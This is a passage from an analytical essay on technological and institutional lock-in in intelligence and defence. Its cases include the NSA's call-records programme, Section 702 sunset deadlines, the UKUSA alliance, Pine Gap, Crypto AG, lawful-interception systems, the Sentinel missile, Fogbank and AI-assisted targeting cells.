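Under another part of Stellarwind, which ended very differently, the NSA collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. From 2006 the NSA collected them under FISA court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act of October 2001. Analysts started with a suspect's number and followed its contacts, at first for up to three steps. If each number has 100 contacts, two steps can reach 10,000 numbers and three can reach a million.

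The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The legal power expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November. From then on, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of an approved target.

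Even this smaller programme gathered 534 million records in 2017, from only 40 targets. In 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it began deleting everything it had collected under the new system. It stopped using the programme in early 2019. The oversight board reported in 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million since 2015 and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of the two led to a new investigation.

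The programme ended mainly because the NSA had stopped wanting it. The FBI could get a particular suspect's call records in other ways, and people were moving from ordinary calls to messaging apps. Under the working test, the existing technology had lost so much value that almost any alternative was better, including doing nothing. Switching was also easy, because the telephone companies already kept the records for their own purposes.

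The legal power was harder to give up. In August 2019 Dan Coats, the outgoing director of national intelligence, confirmed that the programme had stopped but asked Congress to renew the authority permanently, in case it became useful again. Congress let it lapse on 15 March 2020, along with some other powers that the FBI was still using. The House passed a bill that month to renew the FBI's powers, but the Senate did not pass a different version until May. Trump then threatened a veto, and the bill never became law. The FBI could still use its powers in investigations that had begun before they lapsed.

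### What sunset clauses have achieved

A sunset clause means that supporters of a power must get a bill through both houses and past the president to keep it, rather than reformers having to do so to change it. The main deadlines for American surveillance powers since 2001 show how much difference this has made.

| Deadline | Power | What Congress did | Effect on practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2005 | 16 Patriot Act powers | Made 14 permanent in March 2006 and renewed 2 | Little |
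| February 2008 | Protect America Act | Let it lapse, then passed Section 702 | Existing collection continued |
| 2010 and 2011 | Section 215 and two others | Renewed them unchanged | None |
| End of 2012 | Section 702 | Renewed it unchanged | None |
| June 2015 | Section 215 and two others | Replaced bulk collection of telephone records | Bulk collection ended |
| January 2018 | Section 702 | Renewed it with a narrow warrant rule | Little |
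| March 2020 | Section 215 and two others | Let them lapse | The NSA had already stopped the telephone programme |
| April 2024 | Section 702 | Renewed it with 56 changes | FBI searches for Americans continued to fall |
| June 2026 | Section 702 | Let it lapse | Collection continued |

Only the 2015 deadline clearly ended a major form of collection. The 2024 deadline probably changed how the FBI used Section 702. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog summarising a report by the oversight board, FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The board credits changes in the law and in the FBI's own rules, though it worries that agents may now avoid proper searches as well. But the decline had started earlier. The FBI counted close to three million such searches in 2021, more than half of them from one hacking investigation, and tightened its rules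 well before the 2024 vote. Goitein adds that agents used a filtering method whose searches the government did not track, so the true number is unknown.

In 2015 Congress had unusually good information because the leak had made the programme public and the oversight board had examined individual cases. Legislators also had a substitute that the agencies said they could accept. In 2026 they debated Section 702 while the court's latest opinion on it remained classified. One senator said the court had found "major compliance problems", according to the Congressional Record (2026).

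The timing of court approvals can also weaken a deadline. If the court approves new procedures the day before a law expires, collection can continue for almost a year. In 2024 the Biden administration obtained an approval that would have outlasted that April's deadline, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, accused it of bypassing Congress. Letting existing orders continue keeps an accidental lapse from cutting off intelligence overnight, but a grace period of 30 or 60 days would be enough for that, and legislators would still have to take the deadline seriously.

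### Whether renewal shows value

The agencies respond that Congress keeps renewing Section 702 because it works. According to Michigan Public, the government says the programme supplies material for over 60% of the president's daily briefing. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office, quotes Warner as saying in June that the country "couldn't go without 702" for six months.

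The telephone programme supports their case, because the NSA shut it down while still allowed to use it. An agency that held on to every power equally would have kept it. The NSA had also stopped collecting Americans' email records in bulk in 2011, saying the results did not justify the resources. The oversight board's report on telephone records was harsh, but six months later the board found that Section 702 had produced valuable intelligence and helped to uncover terrorist plots.

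The 60% figure is weaker evidence of Section 702's value than it seems. It measures how much the agencies use Section 702, and some of the same information might have reached the president by another route. An agency will also use its most convenient source more as analysts build their work around it. This is how capability lock-in develops, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish the resulting heavy use from high value.

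Legislators have their own reason to renew the programme. They risk being blamed for an attack if they let it lapse, but are unlikely to face comparable blame for renewing it, because people rarely find out that an agent has read their messages. In remarks reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Himes imagined a bombing at Grand Central station in three months' time, with the programme shut down, and said he would have little doubt about the cause.

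The test for rules lock-in is whether the legislature would pass the same law if it started afresh. Many critics of Section 702 accept that the NSA should intercept foreigners abroad, so Congress would very likely authorise some version of it again, but it is more doubtful that it would choose the existing terms. Himes argued for acting before January because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it. He supports the current law and knows the votes well, so this is good evidence that the next Congress would not choose the same terms. If the current Congress renews them in a defence bill that few members are willing to defeat, the next one will have to assemble a majority, and probably get the president's signature, to change them before the next deadline.

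## Intelligence alliances and secret company partnerships

Congress can rewrite Section 702 without another government's consent. It has less control over intelligence from allies, because an agency that shares its work with foreign partners comes to rely on their work in return.

Suppose 100 foreign networks are worth reading, and two agencies can each afford to cover 60 alone. If they divide the list and share the results, each can read all 100 while covering only 50, which saves both of them money. An agency that later leaves the arrangement has only its own 50. To get back to 60, it has to hire linguists, find listening posts and study ciphers for networks its partner used to cover.

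The agency loses 50 networks, 40 of which it could never have afforded alone. Its switching cost is what it would have to rebuild, plus the risk of exposure, since a former partner still knows its methods and targets. Losing the 40 networks is a good reason to value the alliance, but it isn't part of the switching cost.

### The 1946 agreement

The United States and Britain signed their agreement, now called UKUSA, on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime cooperation, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. A redraft from October 1956, included in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), changed the original as little as possible. Both governments promised to exchange what they got from six kinds of work on foreign communications:

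- collecting messages
- acquiring documents and equipment
- analysing the pattern of traffic
- breaking ciphers
- decrypting and translating
- learning how other countries organised their communications

They sent each other raw messages as well as finished reports, continuously and without waiting for a request.

Neither side could withhold any of these products without the other's consent. Methods and techniques were easier to withhold, as long as the side doing so described what was missing well enough to convey its importance. Neither side could reveal the agreement to a third country, or work with one on communications intelligence, unless the other agreed. Each also needed the other's consent before giving the results to anyone who would exploit them commercially.

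Either government could legally end the agreement at any time by giving notice, "should either consider its interests best served by such action". During the negotiations in October 1945, General Bissell, the head of US Army intelligence, had proposed continuing it only as long as it benefited both sides.

Leaving was harder in practice. The agencies ran dedicated communication lines between them, used common ciphers on those lines, posted liaison officers to each other and adopted the same names for foreign cipher systems. These arrangements are useful only when both sides' systems match. Allied purchases of Palantir's software may create a similar tie. According to NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), the duty to protect the intelligence never expired. That duty could bind a retired codebreaker, but no court could enforce it against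 a government that had left.

The two large agencies were wary of depending on each other too much. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British Comint Agreement* sets the detailed terms of 1946 beside those of 1948. In 1946 the negotiators wanted "all possible" division of labour and a gradual merging of effort. Two years later they refused to allocate tasks formally, because each agency might need to move its staff to other targets. They agreed instead to divide work informally, and an agency that gave up a task would try to keep intercepting any messages that only it could receive. In terms that took effect in January 1955, they said that making one agency solely responsible for a major task was undesirable and impracticable as a main principle.

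So the agencies tried, at least on paper, to avoid the specialisation that makes leaving difficult. Informal habits may have led to some specialisation anyway, but there is no good evidence here that either agency would have preferred to leave.

The smaller members had fewer alternatives to the alliance. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA. Under the original terms, Commonwealth countries were neither full parties nor outsiders. American officials had to go through London or get its approval to deal with any of them except Canada, and each country had to accept the shared security rules. Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time* describes Canada, Australia and New Zealand as junior partners that added useful geographical spread.

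In the 1950s, Australia's signals agency in Melbourne was a joint organisation with British and New Zealand staff, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. New Zealand had abruptly closed its own wartime signals organisation in 1945. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) dates the rebuilding from 1946 to 1954, so even a small capability took years to restore.

Both governments kept the terms of the intelligence pact secret until they released the text in 2010, so few legislators could have asked whether those terms still suited their country. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes the pact's promise to share intelligence "as a matter of routine".

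### Pine Gap

A shared ground station ties an alliance to a place. Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, controls American satellites that intercept radio signals, and its antennas have to stay within view of them. The site is so far inland that Soviet ships off the coast could not pick up what the satellites sent down. Australia provides the location for the station, and the United States supplies the satellites, which Australia could not have afforded.

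Australia and the United States signed the treaty establishing Pine Gap on 9 December 1966. By 2016 the base had 33 antenna systems, ten times as many as when it began operating in 1970, according to *Fifty years on, Pine Gap should reform to better serve Australia* (Tanter, 2016). The main building had grown to five times its original size.

Some of this growth came from the closure of Nurrungar, a base in South Australia that received signals from American satellites that detect missile launches. In September 1997 an Australian cabinet committee approved a relay station at Pine Gap to take over its work (Tanter 2019, *Hiding from the light*). Australia could have used the closure to leave the missile-warning system. But Pine Gap already had guards, secure communications and cleared staff, which made it convenient to add another task there, a form of increasing returns.

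The base also affects Australia's decision about whether to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Hood and Cormier explain in *Can Australia Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty without Undermining ANZUS?* that joining would require Australia to stop supporting American nuclear activities through Pine Gap. They see a strong argument that ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, has evolved to require such support. If so, decades of practice have created an obligation that the Australian government did not knowingly accept in 1966.

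It is hard to tell whether Australia is locked in, partly because the people who might judge have lacked the information. When the treaty came up for extension in the late 1990s, the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties asked for a classified briefing, a copy of the secret agreement that governs the base, and a visit, saying it needed these to decide whether the extension was in the national interest. Ministers have long said that Australia has "full knowledge and concurrence" of what happens at Pine Gap. Critics dispute this, and Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026) argues that the government gets few details and little control. However, successive governments have wanted to keep the base, which counts against lock-in.

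### New Zealand's partial exclusion

New Zealand's quarrel with the United States in the 1980s shows what happens to intelligence ties when the rest of an alliance breaks down. David Lange's Labour government, elected in 1984, refused to admit nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. In early 1985 it turned away the USS *Buchanan* because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. Within days Washington cut "visible" intelligence and military ties, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*, and it later stopped guaranteeing New Zealand's security.

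The less visible intelligence ties survived. According to Te Ara's *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, New Zealand's signals agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), kept working in the five-country network and opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989. A secret GCSB report for 1985–86 later turned up in Lange's private papers. The NZ Herald reported that the flow of American intelligence had dropped but that GCSB had kept significant links with American agencies. A passage quoted in Schneier's *New Zealand Espionage History* (2006) shows that GCSB was also writing reports from raw messages that the NSA and GCHQ supplied.

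GCSB evidently could not have done much of its work alone, which fits the idea of capability lock-in. But this dependence gave Washington limited influence over New Zealand's other policies. New Zealand accepted the loss of some intelligence and put its nuclear ban into law in 1987. The United States could share less intelligence without stopping entirely, so it could punish New Zealand and still keep a useful partner in the South Pacific.

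New Zealand never tried to leave, so nobody learned what it would have lost by leaving. Lange may not have known there was a decision to make. In a foreword to Hager's *Secret Power* (1996), he wrote that he had not realised the country belonged to an integrated international network until he read the book. If he did not know this as prime minister, the arrangement may have survived because nobody senior had to defend it, just as SHAMROCK lasted until someone senior did.

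### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments that did not know two intelligence services had come to own it. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had designed a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In 1951 he met the American cryptologist William Friedman, and their meeting reportedly laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding" that Hagelin would sell his best models only to countries Washington approved and offer the others older, weaker ones (National Security Archive, 2020). The CIA later paid him to continue, and in the 1960s the NSA designed the inner workings of the company's first fully electronic machine.

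In 1970, as Hagelin retired, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company in equal shares for about $5.75 million. They signed the agreement in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. A good cipher machine produces a stream of characters with no usable pattern. The agencies weakened some of Crypto's machines so that the stream looked random but repeated soon enough for NSA computers to find the pattern.

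Crypto had more than 120 client countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to a Washington Post count quoted by Leichter (2020) in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*. The Soviet Union and China never bought its machines. At times in the 1980s, the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, according to the Post's investigation, also titled *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020). The CIA and the BND shared the profits from selling the equipment that exposed Crypto's customers.

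Every year more people could have discovered the secret. In 1977 the NSA complained that it had suddenly become unable to read Syrian diplomatic messages. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, had gone to Damascus to deal with complaints and fixed the weakness without permission. The company's chief executive, who knew about the owners, fired him. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he would stay quiet, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*.

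A worse scare came in March 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who did not know that the CIA and the BND owned the company. Iran held him for nine months and released him for $1 million, which the BND paid after the CIA refused to contribute. Bühler then began telling journalists his suspicions, and in 1993 the BND sold its half of the company to the CIA for $17 million.

### Why Germany left and the CIA stayed

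Germany and the United States both risked exposure, but Germany had more to lose. They were reading the messages of allies as well as enemies, and German officials had often been appalled at how eagerly the Americans spied on allies. After reunification in 1990, Germany had less need for Cold War intelligence and wanted closer ties with the European neighbours whose messages it had been reading.

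Germany could also leave easily because the CIA, which already knew the secret, was willing to buy its share. The sale didn't require closing the company or alarming customers. Once the CIA owned the whole company, it had no similar buyer. An honest new owner might have repaired the machines or discovered what was wrong with them, and closing the company would have ended a very productive source of intelligence.

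However, the CIA had little wish to leave. In its internal history, it called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century" (The Guardian, 2020), so it would probably have made the same purchase again and was not locked in. The company's value fell as governments moved from special machines to encryption software, and in 2018 the owners broke it up and sold its parts.

In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story, drawing on the CIA history and an oral history that German intelligence officials had compiled in 2008. The Swiss government ordered an inquiry. Germany had sold its share and left the partnership 27 years earlier, but it could still be exposed for its earlier role, and the reports named it alongside the United States.

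It is harder to explain why some customers kept buying. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of 'Crypto AG' Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020) notes that the Baltimore Sun had reported on the company in a 1995 series. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, argues that only the documents were new. After the disclosures of the 1990s, several governments suspended their contracts, but Iran, which had jailed the salesman, soon resumed buying. Some customers may have been locked in, because a foreign ministry that changes its cipher machines has to replace them in every embassy and may not trust the other sellers either. Others may have believed the company's denials, as German officers had believed in Enigma.

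### Interception built into telephone networks

Governments have also required domestic telephone companies to build in access for the police. Investigators used to tap calls by attaching a device to the suspect's line. By the early 1990s, digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding were making this difficult, and the FBI warned Congress that it might be unable to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

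Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required carriers to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police without the suspect noticing. A carrier employee, rather than a police officer, must switch on each interception. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt older equipment. In 2005, regulators extended the requirement to broadband and many internet telephone services. Many other countries have similar laws, so equipment makers include an interception function in the switches they sell around the world.

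Intruders in Greece used that function against the government. Vodafone's Greek network ran on Ericsson switches, and Ericsson had added the function in a software update. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that operators use to manage and log interceptions. The function remained on the switches unused, like the export-grade ciphers left on web servers. In 2004 somebody installed hidden code that turned it on for about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, and sent copies of the calls to prepaid mobile phones. The taps left no trace in the normal records and were discovered in early 2005 only because a fault in the intruders' code stopped some text messages from arriving.

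In autumn 2024 American officials and journalists disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large US telephone companies. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had copied some of the information that police requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to find out which of its agents the FBI was watching. The hackers also stole ordinary call records, and they got in partly through poorly maintained network equipment. Removing the phone companies' interception systems would have protected the police requests but not kept the hackers out.

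These systems would still be difficult to remove. A carrier that removed them on its own would be breaking the law. If one country repealed its law, the function would remain in equipment designed for all the others, as it did in the Greek switches. American judges approve roughly two thousand wiretaps a year, and no older method works on modern networks. Police forces therefore have capability lock-in, although carriers can choose between several equipment suppliers.

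The police also have a good case for keeping the interfaces. A wiretap can reveal the plans of people who write little down, but a carrier can't obey a court order for one if it has no way to intercept communications. Police can hack a suspect's phone instead, but this depends on software flaws that the manufacturer has not repaired, and other people can exploit the same flaws. An interception that the carrier's staff switch on and log is easier to supervise. The Greek network lacked that log, so the affair is a better argument for securing interfaces than for abolishing them. It is harder to say the same of the American intrusions, because the carriers had been running their interception systems for decades and still failed to protect them.

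American officials mostly looked for protection elsewhere. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message. The 1994 law does not require carriers to decrypt messages when they do not hold the key, so a wiretap reveals little of what people say on these apps. As more people take this advice, the police will get less from the wiretap interfaces, but carriers will still have to maintain and defend them.

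## How the skills and factories for the alternative disappear

Police forces can't go back to attaching a device to a suspect's telephone line, because telephone companies have replaced the equipment that made it possible. Armed forces lose older options too. After a service adopts a technology, it stops training people in the alternative, and the factories that supplied the alternative close or turn to other work. Going back then costs more each year, even if the adopted technology never improves. The naval reactor, by contrast, gained much of its lead because engineers kept improving it.

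Suppose an army drops a method that 100 specialists know. Each year a tenth of the remaining specialists leave, and the army trains no replacements. Training a new specialist costs 1 unit, and going back to the old method would bring a gain of 40 units. After four years the army has lost 34 specialists, so going back would cost 34 units and is still worthwhile. After five years it has lost 41, so going back would cost more than the gain. The army is then locked in by the working test, although neither method has changed.

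Real losses are probably less smooth. A few remaining specialists can teach others, but once the last one leaves, the army has to work out the method again. Factories have a similar threshold, because a plant that makes ten missiles a year needs many of the same machines and staff as one that makes fifty. A government that cuts its orders may therefore save little until it closes the plant.

### Production lines and the next contract

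In 1977 the political scientist James Kurth told Congress that the US government chose weapons partly to keep production lines busy (Joint Committee on Defense Production, *Defense Industrial Base*, 1977). He identified nine major aerospace production lines and argued that when one neared the end of a large contract, the government gave it another, usually for a more advanced weapon of the same general type. He called this the "follow-on imperative". Production of the new weapon usually began within a year of production of the old one ending. For aircraft, this meant awarding the contract about three years ahead, to leave time for development.

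Kurth thought the imperative could explain 15 of the 17 major contracts awarded between 1960 and 1977.

| Production line | Main products | Order of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Land-based missiles | Minuteman, Minuteman III, MX |
| Lockheed, California | Submarine missiles | Polaris, Poseidon, Trident |
| Lockheed, Georgia | Transport aircraft | C-130, C-141, C-5A, then changes to the last two |
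| General Dynamics | Bombers and fighters | B-58, F-111, F-16 |
| Rockwell | Bombers | B-70, then B-1 after a gap |
| Rockwell | Spacecraft | Apollo, space shuttle |
| McDonnell | Fighters | F-4, F-15 |
| Douglas | Anti-missile missiles | Nike Zeus, Spartan |
| Grumman | Naval fighters and aircraft parts | Part of the F-111, then F-14 |
| Vought | Naval attack aircraft and fighters | F-8, A-7 |

Kurth explained that many senior officers saw a large production line as a national resource, and that the Pentagon would find it risky to let one close. For example, only three of the nine lines were likely to compete for a large bomber. Six of the nine were in California, Texas and New York, which have many electoral votes. If Kurth was right, the government pays to preserve the factories it already uses, while a different kind of weapon, for which no factory has ever existed, has no workforce or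 members of Congress to defend it.

Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official, accepted at the same hearing that the pattern existed, but argued that a company running out of work often wins on merit because it puts its best people on the next bid and offers a low price. Kurth replied that officials had overruled the technical selection board in at least three cases, when it preferred Boeing for the F-111 and the C-5A, and Martin for Apollo. As a counter-example, Gansler cited a helicopter contract that the Pentagon had just given to a company with a large existing order, although a rival, Vertol, badly needed the work.

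Some of Kurth's matches are loose. He counted the F-111, a fighter-bomber, as the successor to a bomber, and included the MX while it was still in development. Kurth later limited the claim. According to the abstract of Kurth (1984), *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, his theory does not easily fit the decision to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, which strategic and bureaucratic reasons explain better. So the theory may be better at predicting who will build a weapon than whether the government will want it.

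Later events mostly matched Kurth's predictions. He had expected Boeing to get either the MX or a cruise missile, and Boeing won the air-launched cruise missile in 1980. The government revived Rockwell's B-1 in 1981 and ordered more C-5s from Lockheed in 1982. But military spending was also rising rapidly in this period, and many companies won contracts. Vought, which Kurth thought was in trouble, never won another contract for a complete new aircraft.

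Military leaders sometimes make the same argument openly. As the space shuttle programme neared its end, General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, warned that the country might lose the ability to make large solid rocket motors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Disappearing Industrial Base*. The danger may well have been real, but generals who want new missiles and companies that want to build them have reason to exaggerate such dangers.

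### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the US Air Force's planned replacement for Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile. Minuteman III was intended to serve for 10 years but has been in operation for over 50, according to GAO.

Kurth's theory correctly predicts that the government would buy another missile of the same type, but wrongly predicts that Boeing would build it. Boeing, which had built Minuteman III, withdrew from the competition in 2019, complaining that Northrop Grumman had an unfair advantage after buying one of the two remaining American makers of large rocket motors. That left the government with little choice of supplier, and Northrop Grumman won the contract as the only bidder.

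On 18 January 2024 the air force notified Congress that its Sentinel missile programme had a "critical" cost breach, a rise of at least 25% in the cost of each unit, according to the Department of Defense. The law then required the Pentagon to end the programme unless it certified, among other things, that Sentinel was essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. The estimated overrun rose from 37% in January to 81% by July, when the department certified the programme anyway, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*.

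The new estimate was $140.9 billion, which implies an earlier estimate of about $78 billion. Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* adds that the figure excludes a new warhead expected to cost $15.9 billion. The Pentagon did not publish a report of its review, so outsiders could not check how it compared the alternatives. William LaPlante, the official in charge, said the department also knew "the risks of not modernizing our nuclear forces".

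Most of the increase came from the launch sites and control centres rather than the missile. The air force had planned to reuse Minuteman's silos, but analysis showed that much of the old infrastructure was too worn or too expensive to upgrade, so in spring 2025 it decided to build new silos. It now plans 450, and as many as 120 could be on land it does not yet own, according to Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*.

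General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said that building a new missile of this kind "hasn't been done in six decades" (Defense One, 2026). His description fits the silos better than the missile, because the MX missile entered service in 1986 but the air force put it in converted Minuteman silos. Few people who built the original silos can still be working.

In early December 2026 the programme still lacked approval for full engineering development, which the 2024 review had withdrawn. An official said on 5 December that the Pentagon was close to restoring it (Wolfe 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). A few months earlier, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* had reported that new cost figures were not ready. Engineers had stacked a complete inert missile in September, and the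 air force expected flight tests in 2027 (Stassis 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). GAO had earlier listed the first flight for March 2028 and noted that the software design was unfinished.

The air force may have to operate Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, because its replacement is delayed. Officials think this is feasible, but they told GAO that parts of the ground electronics could wear out unpredictably, according to Arms Control Today's *GAO: ‘Feasible’ to Operate Minuteman III Through 2050*. Each test launch also uses up a missile, and production ended in the 1970s. Keeping the missile therefore becomes a worse alternative each year, though more slowly than the original plan to replace it by 2036 implied.

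The United States could also give up land-based missiles and rely on the submarines and bombers it already has, which would not require rebuilding any lost factories. Successive governments have wanted all three, and a government that would choose land-based missiles again is not locked in to them, however much they cost. Sentinel is therefore better evidence that old infrastructure decays and suppliers disappear than that the United States is unable to give up land-based missiles.

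### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

When a factory closes, its workers take with them knowledge that may exist nowhere else. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, call this tacit knowledge. They distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody could, so people have to learn it from each other or by trial and error.

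MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons, using the history of their spread and the recollections of designers. They concluded that if design stopped and the last designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A government could build them again, but it would have to repeat some of the work of inventing them.

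Britain's experience fits this argument. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, yet Britain needed almost six years, from January 1947 to October 1952, to build and test its own. The American project had taken about three. But Britain also had less money and had to build its own plants to make plutonium, so lost know-how explains only part of the difference.

An American experiment in the 1960s suggests, however, that a state could recover a basic bomb design fairly quickly. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a design that the laboratory judged workable. They did not have to make the plutonium, shape the parts or assemble the weapon, where much of the tacit knowledge would matter, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long production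 would take.

The same loss of knowledge that locks governments into a technology could also help nuclear disarmament last. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with changes to materials, institutions and the way people think about the weapons.

The United States has paid to preserve its knowledge of nuclear weapons. It stopped full nuclear tests in 1992, but its laboratories kept doing smaller underground experiments with plutonium and used supercomputers to simulate explosions. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, this work helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists. Senior managers at the laboratories said the weapons' reliability ultimately rests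 on the judgement of such experts.

### Fogbank

Even the United States lost part of this knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in several American warheads, including the submarine-carried W76. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 until 1989, and the government then shut the plant down. About a decade later, officials decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The plant had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had run it had retired or left.

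Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the material did not come out right. According to a later account from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed to work. The new plant purified that ingredient more thoroughly, which removed the impurity. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone.

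The government spent about $69 million on the problem and delivered the first refurbished warheads late. But it recovered the process within a few years, at a small cost compared with the rest of its nuclear programme. It still had old samples to compare with the new material, and laboratories able to find the difference. A country without these might have had to design a different warhead.

Fogbank also shows that training successors is not always enough. An apprentice would have learned the same steps with the same ingredients, and might have been just as puzzled when the supplier changed.

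### Navigation by the stars

The US Navy recovered a lost skill much more easily. In 1998, the Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation, the art of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. Satellite navigation with GPS was faster and far more accurate, and the course was notoriously difficult. The academy resumed teaching it in the 2015–16 academic year because of worries that an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

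The break had lasted 17 years, so officers who had learned the skill before 1998 were still serving. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because its graduates needed it for their licences. The method was also in textbooks, and the instruments were cheap. Little of the knowledge was tacit, apart from the practised skill of taking a good reading from a moving deck.

This was only a partial reversal. The new course was much shorter than the old one, and a good navigator with a sextant can usually place a ship only to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to guide a missile. Reviving the skill made sailors less dependent on satellites for navigation, but the navy also uses GPS to aim weapons and synchronise its networks, and the stars can't replace it for those tasks.

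### Blast and fire

An institution may also never develop the alternative because all its experts specialise in something else. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes how American nuclear planners calculated blast damage but for decades left out fire damage. Eden argues that weapons of about 100 kilotons (roughly seven times the power of the Hiroshima bomb) or more would usually destroy a much larger area of a city by fire than by blast.

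The planners worked out how much pressure a building could withstand and within what distance of the explosion the pressure would exceed that. They thought fire depended too much on the weather and on what was in the buildings to be predictable. Eden replies that a very large fire creates its own winds, which makes local weather less important, and that scientists could have predicted fire damage about as well as blast damage if they had worked on it for as long.

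Eden traces the difference to the air force's earlier habits. Before the Second World War its officers planned to destroy particular factories with explosives, so they wanted to know about blast. After the war the planners hired structural engineers, who improved the blast calculations and made them part of the routine for choosing targets. Engineers who understood fire had helped plan the incendiary raids on Japan but did not get a similar role in nuclear planning. Each improvement in the blast method made predictions of fire damage look less scientific by comparison. By the early 1990s a team led by the physicist Harold Brode had developed a way to predict fire damage, but Eden reports that the planners still did not adopt it.

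Planners may have ignored fire for other reasons. Fire matters little for a missile silo, and a planner who must be sure of destroying a target may reasonably ignore an effect that might not occur. Leaving out fire also makes each bomb look less destructive, which helps to justify buying more of them. Eden gives more weight to expertise than to self-interest, which fits the timing, since the preference for blast began before anyone had a nuclear arsenal to defend.

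This kind of loss affects the working test's estimate of V(new), the value of the best alternative. The planners undervalued the alternative because they had nobody whose job was to show that fire could be calculated. An institution in this position may believe it chose freely because it has never employed the people who would disagree.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

AI could remove skilled people from military work much faster than retirement does. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, provides the best-known figure. A targeting cell identifies targets and matches them to weapons. In exercises, the corps used a cell of about 20 people with the Maven Smart System, which combines military data and AI models. According to the study, this cell performed as well as the one used in the 2003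 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people.

Nobody ran the two cells side by side on the same targets. The comparison is between a staff in an exercise and one in a real war, and it relies heavily on the judgement of people who used the system. In Iraq the staff had to work around the clock for weeks against an enemy who was trying to deceive them. Software engineers, data specialists and analysts at other agencies may also now do work that the 2003 total included, without being counted among the 20. The corps can plausibly do the job with far fewer people, but the ratio of one hundred to one is only a rough estimate.

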